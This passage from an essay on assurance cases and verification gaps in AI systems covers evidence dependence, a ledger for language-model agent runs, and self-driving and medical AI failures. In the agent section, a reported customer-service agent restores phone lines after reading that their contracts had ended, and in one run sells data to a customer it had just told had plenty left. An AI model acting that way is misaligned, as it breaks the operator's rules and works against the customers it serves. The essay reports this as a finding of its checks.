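Now suppose one contractor labelled the images for both campaigns, and there is a 5% chance that its instructions hide the flaw, perhaps by telling labellers to leave out anyone who is hard to see. In that case a flawed detector passes both. Otherwise it passes each campaign independently with a probability of 5.26%, which keeps the total for a single campaign at 10%. It then passes both with a probability of

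*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 5.3%*

| Campaigns passed | Chance of a flaw, independent campaigns | Chance of a flaw, shared labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.2% |

When the campaigns share labels, the second roughly halves the remaining doubt instead of cutting it tenfold, and the third adds almost nothing. A hundred more campaigns would leave the doubt at 1.2%. Paying a second contractor to relabel a sample of the images would probably be cheaper and more informative than running more campaigns.

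A shared simulator has the same effect if it makes pedestrians stand out too clearly. So does using the same earlier version of the detector to suggest labels for both campaigns, if the labellers did not add what it missed.

The usual formula for combining independent evidence needs care when the independence is itself uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a claim about software for which testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, so confidence rises to 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two are sufficiently independent, which gives 89.5%, less than testing alone. But this leaves out the case where the two are not independent, in which testing still gives 95%. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

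For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability for each link. In their example, software and the expected answers for its tests both derive from one specification. An incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time. If the team tests only when reviewers consider the specification easy to test against, this falls to 13%. They made up the probabilities, so the example only illustrates how much the results may depend on the source of the expected answers.

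### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

All these methods rely on people to spot a missing requirement or a bad inference, but there is little evidence about how well people do this. Graydon and Holloway found two studies with human participants among the publications on the 12 methods, and neither measured it.

In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students rated the strength of example arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same argument twice, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument. Their ratings differed from the method's results by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points. This similarity doesn't show that the method's results were correct, because both they and the students' ratings could have been wrong. Cyra and Górski had also used the students' answers to calibrate the method, and did not report how they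 avoided testing it on the same data.

Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Their answers measure the experts' opinion of the method, not its accuracy. The method's questions about a hazard log include whether different people wrote and verified it, and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway show that a log could score very highly even if both engineers were known to be incompetent, because the records of their incompetence count as information.

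In a more useful experiment, researchers would plant flaws in a case and count how many reviewers noticed them. They could, for example, remove R2, the requirement about pose, from the pedestrian detector's case.

The same experiment could test a reply to the common criticism that people who write a case for safety tend to look for evidence that supports it. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), proponents of Assurance 2.0 reduce this confirmation bias by actively searching for defeaters and writing counterclaims and counter-cases. If half the reviewers had to write a case *against* the detector, researchers could see whether they found the missing requirement more often.

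The evidence for eliminative induction so far is mainly reports from users. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 that satisfied its auditors. It switched to eliminative induction for the 2018 certification and believes this makes a case "more honest". That is plausible, since the method gives engineers a reason to write down their doubts. But engineers who share an assumption with the people who wrote the case are unlikely to question it in a counter-case, so the search for defeaters needs outsiders for much the same reason that a second test campaign needs new labels.

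### Open-ended language and images

A team can at least try to list the light levels and poses that a pedestrian detector will meet, but not the sentences that a customer might type to an AI agent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, therefore organises the evidence around written requirements and keeps an explicit record of what remains unchecked.

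Huang examined 456 recorded runs of an agent handling simulated telephone customers, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The table shows how many runs had at least one suspected problem as he added checks.

| Check added | What it examines | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | The whole run, against 19 written rules | 391 |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own readings justify its action | 401 |
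| Early-warning monitor | Signs during a run that it will fail | 407 |

The rule checker found 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended. The benchmark had scored 22 of them as successes. In another run, the agent twice read that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold them more. The agent broke no written rule, but the support check flagged the run.

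The monitor is an example of dependent evidence in real data. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that failed the benchmark, compared with about 93 expected if the two were independent. Huang counts them as "one witness, not two" because the monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels. When trained on those labels, it detected none of the 30 restored lines.

For each requirement, Huang's ledger records the system, the kind of evidence, and whether the requirement is established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Blocking the forbidden restorations with conventional software establishes the rule against them exactly, provided that every relevant call passes through the block. This applies only to the system with the block, and the ledger still lists 30 violations for the system without it. For a rule with no violations in any of the 456 runs, he calculates an upper limit of 2.6%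 on the violation rate, treating the 114 tasks as independent tests. Counting all 456 runs as independent would have given 0.66%.

No check flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not count them as compliant. He puts them in what he calls the residual, along with the unmet and unaddressed requirements. The ledger also has an entry, marked "unaddressed", for rules missing from the list. That entry can't show how many rules are missing, but it keeps readers from taking the rest of the ledger as complete.

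For a fixed list of requirements, adding a method can never increase the number of unaddressed ones. Discovering a new requirement can. A team that reports only the size of this gap will therefore seem to do worse when it learns something, so it should report newly discovered requirements separately. (The agent used a model from February 2025, and Huang used simple stand-ins for several of the methods. The counts are a test of the accounting and say little about current agents.)

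Driving models that combine vision and language face both problems, since they take camera images and spoken or written instructions. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator. They use two templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. They divide the argument by what the car is doing instead of trying to list instructions. The categories are being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.

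This is a sensible choice because there are far fewer manoeuvres than possible passenger instructions, but it leaves the difficulty within each branch. The claim "The model rejects dangerous instructions while reversing" still covers an unlimited number of sentences and scenes, so the evidence has to come from a sample. Some dangers also occur in more than one of the nine situations. An instruction to ignore cyclists could be dangerous in any of them, and tests designed around one manoeuvre at a time might never include it. Yu and colleagues expect safety analysts to extend the templates when they find such deficits. Adding a sideclaim about whether the nine situations are complete would at least prompt analysts to look for them.

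### Writing the completeness statement

A person eventually has to make a decision based on the assurance case. A slide from NCC Group (2024) gives wording for the evaluator's summary. After referring to the case and other documents, the evaluator writes, "I judge the proposed system to be" adequately safe, or unsafe. An evaluator can defend a judgement that verification is complete if it rests on a statement with five parts. The table gives an invented example for the pedestrian detector.

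| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 on the production computer; dry or wet roads by day or under street lights; no snow |
| List of items and its origin | Four requirements and all pairs of 12 conditions, from the hazard analysis of 1 March; an outside team added two of the conditions |
| Measure | At least 300 independently recorded crossings for each pair, with separate results for each |
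| Gaps | Simulated tests only for two pairs; one labelling contractor for all images; no separate results by clothing; about 0.3% of crossings expected to be of an unrecorded type |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Retraining, a new camera or a new country; five consecutive missed detections of the same person; more than 1% of crossings of an unrecorded type |

An assessor who knows where the list came from can judge what it may have left out. The gaps need as much detail as the results. An operator who read only that "some conditions require further testing" would not know to avoid the two pairs that the team had tested only in simulation.

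*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) uses the limit of five missed detections as an example of a safety performance indicator. Like the indicators in UL 4600, it is tied to a specific claim in the assurance case, and a violation triggers an investigation. The car can count missed detections only if a second source, such as a laser scanner or a later image, shows that a person was there. The manufacturer therefore has to include that source in the design before release.

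Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the existing evidence concerns a model that the application no longer uses. The developer therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version, or a way to detect an update and suspend the completeness claim until the new version has passed the tests.

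## What failures in service reveal

An assurance case lists the gaps its writers know about. Accidents and recalls expose others, and the official reports sometimes describe what the developers checked and what they missed. The most detailed public records are about self-driving cars.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed how the driving software had interpreted her:

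| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
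| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was not at a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road.

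The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. By then the braking its limits allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

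Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.

The company's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. In the preceding 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, mostly because other vehicles hit them. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Ten years of crash records for that stretch of road also listed no pedestrian injuries.

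A better warning was visible on the street itself. The central reservation had four signs prohibiting people from crossing there, next to a brick pattern that looked like a path. A city usually puts up such signs because it expects people to cross. An engineer who had walked the route with the list of requirements could have noticed that a requirement was missing.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it can't avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This shows that Uber fixed the known fault, but it is weak evidence about other faults, because the engineers changed the software knowing about this crash.

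### Stopping correctly, then moving again

In several later cases, a car correctly stopped but then moved again when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024).

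Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response here because the car had not correctly detected what had happened. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

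Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's explanation, as reported by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a car that had hit someone low on the ground in front of it might pull over when it should have stayed where it was. A scenario test that ends at the first impact cannot reveal this fault. Cruise has not published its full set of tests, so it is unclear whether any of them continued past the first impact.

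Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had a similar problem with school buses in 2025. American drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too early. The company traced this to two pieces of software in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a stopped car was in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road.

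Both parts had a reasonable purpose, and the older one had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

It is still not clear whether the fix worked. The Austin school district counted 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave reassurances about software updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have received the update yet. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the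 fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update may therefore have removed the fault described in the recall but left other ways for a car to pass a stopped school bus.

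Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it.

A Waymo recall in November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

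The faults in all of these cases, and in Uber's, depend on what the software stores or does over several seconds. A test set of separate images can't reveal them, even if it covers every combination of weather and light.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo also had to return to a freeway problem it had already tried to fix. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

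*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Starting 11 November, California banned Waymo from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the state's reason, "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then halted freeway driving everywhere and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, though it had not yet found a permanent remedy.

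The first recall filing describes 13 incidents in 38 days, and the second describes 11 in 40 days. The June update may still have helped. The fleet had grown, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, so the cars may have driven many more freeway miles per incident in the autumn. The incidents are also not independent, since several cars can meet the same closure on one day. But the update clearly did not justify a claim that the problem was solved.

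Before it had a software fix for flooded roads, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop in this situation. At least in this case, the car detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Also on 20 April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude such roads from the approved scope of operation when the risk of flooding was high.

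Narrowing the ODD like this is quick and needs no new evidence about how cars handle floods, but it does need evidence that the restriction works. A company that excludes flooded roads has to know which roads will flood from weather forecasts and maps, which the original tests of the car may not have covered.

### People in the safety argument

Uber's safety argument relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. Before the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention because the system usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed its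 operators' behaviour. It could have measured their attention from the recordings without new tests. After the crash, it added a second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

Remote assistants need similar checks. A company could send them scenes with known answers, under the same time pressure as in operation, and measure how often the assistants are wrong. The scenes should be ones that made a car ask for help. These are probably harder than average, so testing assistants on ordinary scenes would overestimate their accuracy in operation.

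The best-known example in medicine is a model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, developed the model with data from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

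*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. On 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

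In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but a later study of the original model pointed to another problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's AUC was about 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, so it was least useful when a warning would have helped most. Epic's customers needed a test that counted only warnings given before the staff had acted.

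### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one, a route that often requires no clinical trial.

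Testing on patients may reveal faults before release, which would explain the link with validation. The study can't establish this, because companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure to launch early could explain this, as could large companies' higher sales, which give users more chances to notice a fault.

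The 6.3% figure is also not a failure rate for learned components. An AI-enabled scanner has motors, cables and conventional software, and a fault in any of them can lead to a recall. A learned component that misses a few more tumours than it should may never cause a recall, because each miss looks like an ordinary diagnostic error.

### Causes, and the evidence that could have exposed them

The table sorts the failures by cause. Some appear more than once because several things went wrong together.

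| Cause | Failure | Earlier evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Uber: no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Comparing the requirements with how people use the test route |
| Missing requirement | Waymo: cars slow down for floods on fast roads but may not stop | Tests that combine deep water with higher speed limits |
| Condition outside the list | Cruise: a person under the car after a collision | Scenarios that begin with a collision and continue until help arrives |
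| Condition outside the list | Waymo: an officer directing traffic disappears from view | Scenarios in which an important person or signal is hidden for a few seconds |
| Interaction between components | Uber: a new classification erased the tracking history | Recorded drives, checked for objects whose classification keeps changing |
| Interaction between components | Waymo: predictions about buses triggered the feature for priority vehicles | Tests of the whole system that last until the bus drives away |
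| Change after verification | Waymo: the release of August 2025 | Repeating the old school-bus scenarios on each new release |
| Change after verification | Epic: use in hospitals unlike those that supplied the data | A trial at each hospital, with alerts hidden from staff |
| Wrong assumption about people | Uber: an attentive operator | Existing recordings of operators |
| Wrong assumption about people | Waymo: a remote assistant who answers correctly | Test questions with known answers |
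| Wrong assumption about people | Epic: warnings that come before doctors suspect sepsis | Scoring only the warnings given before staff act |

The sorting depends partly on judgement. Waymo may have had a written requirement to stay stopped for school buses and tested it badly, or it may have had no separate requirement for the waiting period. The recall filing doesn't show which. The construction zones are missing from the table for a similar reason. Waymo certainly knew that roads have construction zones, so the gap was probably in the evidence for how its cars handled particular kinds of closure.

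Few of these failures required a large test programme to find. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA, so the 12 known citations came from roughly 14 million miles of driving, or one per 1.2 million miles. Random test driving would therefore have been a slow way to find the fault. A directed test, in which a car running the new release repeatedly approached one bus, might have found it in an afternoon, though the fault did not appear at every bus.

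### A low crash rate with known gaps

Waymo's published comparisons of its cars with human drivers are very favourable. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, cover the period to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare and the estimate depends on very few of them.

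Waymo later reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles to September 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats these percentages, along with a 92% reduction in crashes involving pedestrians. The last figure matches the "12 times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes that Waymo's safety chief claimed when announcing the school-bus recall, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. By September 2026, according to Rivers, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

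These distances are still too short for a strong claim about deaths, but the reduction in injuries is probably real. It is also compatible with every failure described above. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis have nine. If an unknown fault causes one more crash, the reduction falls from 91% to 90%. Nobody could detect that change in the statistics, even if the victim was a child getting off a school bus and every car in the fleet had the same fault.

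A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents, so neither raised its injury figures. The 2025 comparisons also provide almost no evidence about freeways, because Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until that November. California could therefore call the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard without contradicting Waymo's safety record on city streets.

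A supporter of robotaxis could reasonably say that the average crash rate matters most to the public. If the cars prevent nine out of ten serious crashes, keeping them off the road until someone has found every fault would injure more people than the faults do. This is a good argument for allowing the cars to operate, but it does not show that their verification is complete or give the company a reason to leave a known fault in place.

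### Cases selected by their outcome

Accident reports are a biased sample of verification gaps. Investigators study a gap when it causes harm or when someone records a near miss. A fault that has not yet been triggered leaves no report. The cases above therefore show that certain kinds of gap exist, but their proportions in the table don't measure how common each kind is.

Hindsight also makes each missing test look obvious. A test with a school bus that stays at the kerb for a minute seems easy to think of now, but before September 2025 it was one of an enormous number of equally simple tests, most of which would have found nothing. To judge whether a team was careless, an assessor would need to see which tests it considered and why it left some out.

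That information is rarely public. Manufacturers write their own recall filings, which usually describe the fault and the remedy but not the argument that persuaded the company to release the software. Early accounts can also be incomplete. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. The Uber case is unusually well documented because the NTSB obtained the vehicle's data and published a detailed reconstruction.

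For the same reason, recall counts are a poor way to compare companies. Waymo filed several recalls for faults that had injured nobody, after its own monitoring or local officials detected them. A competitor with no recalls might have safer software, fewer cars on the road, or nobody checking how its cars behave around school buses.
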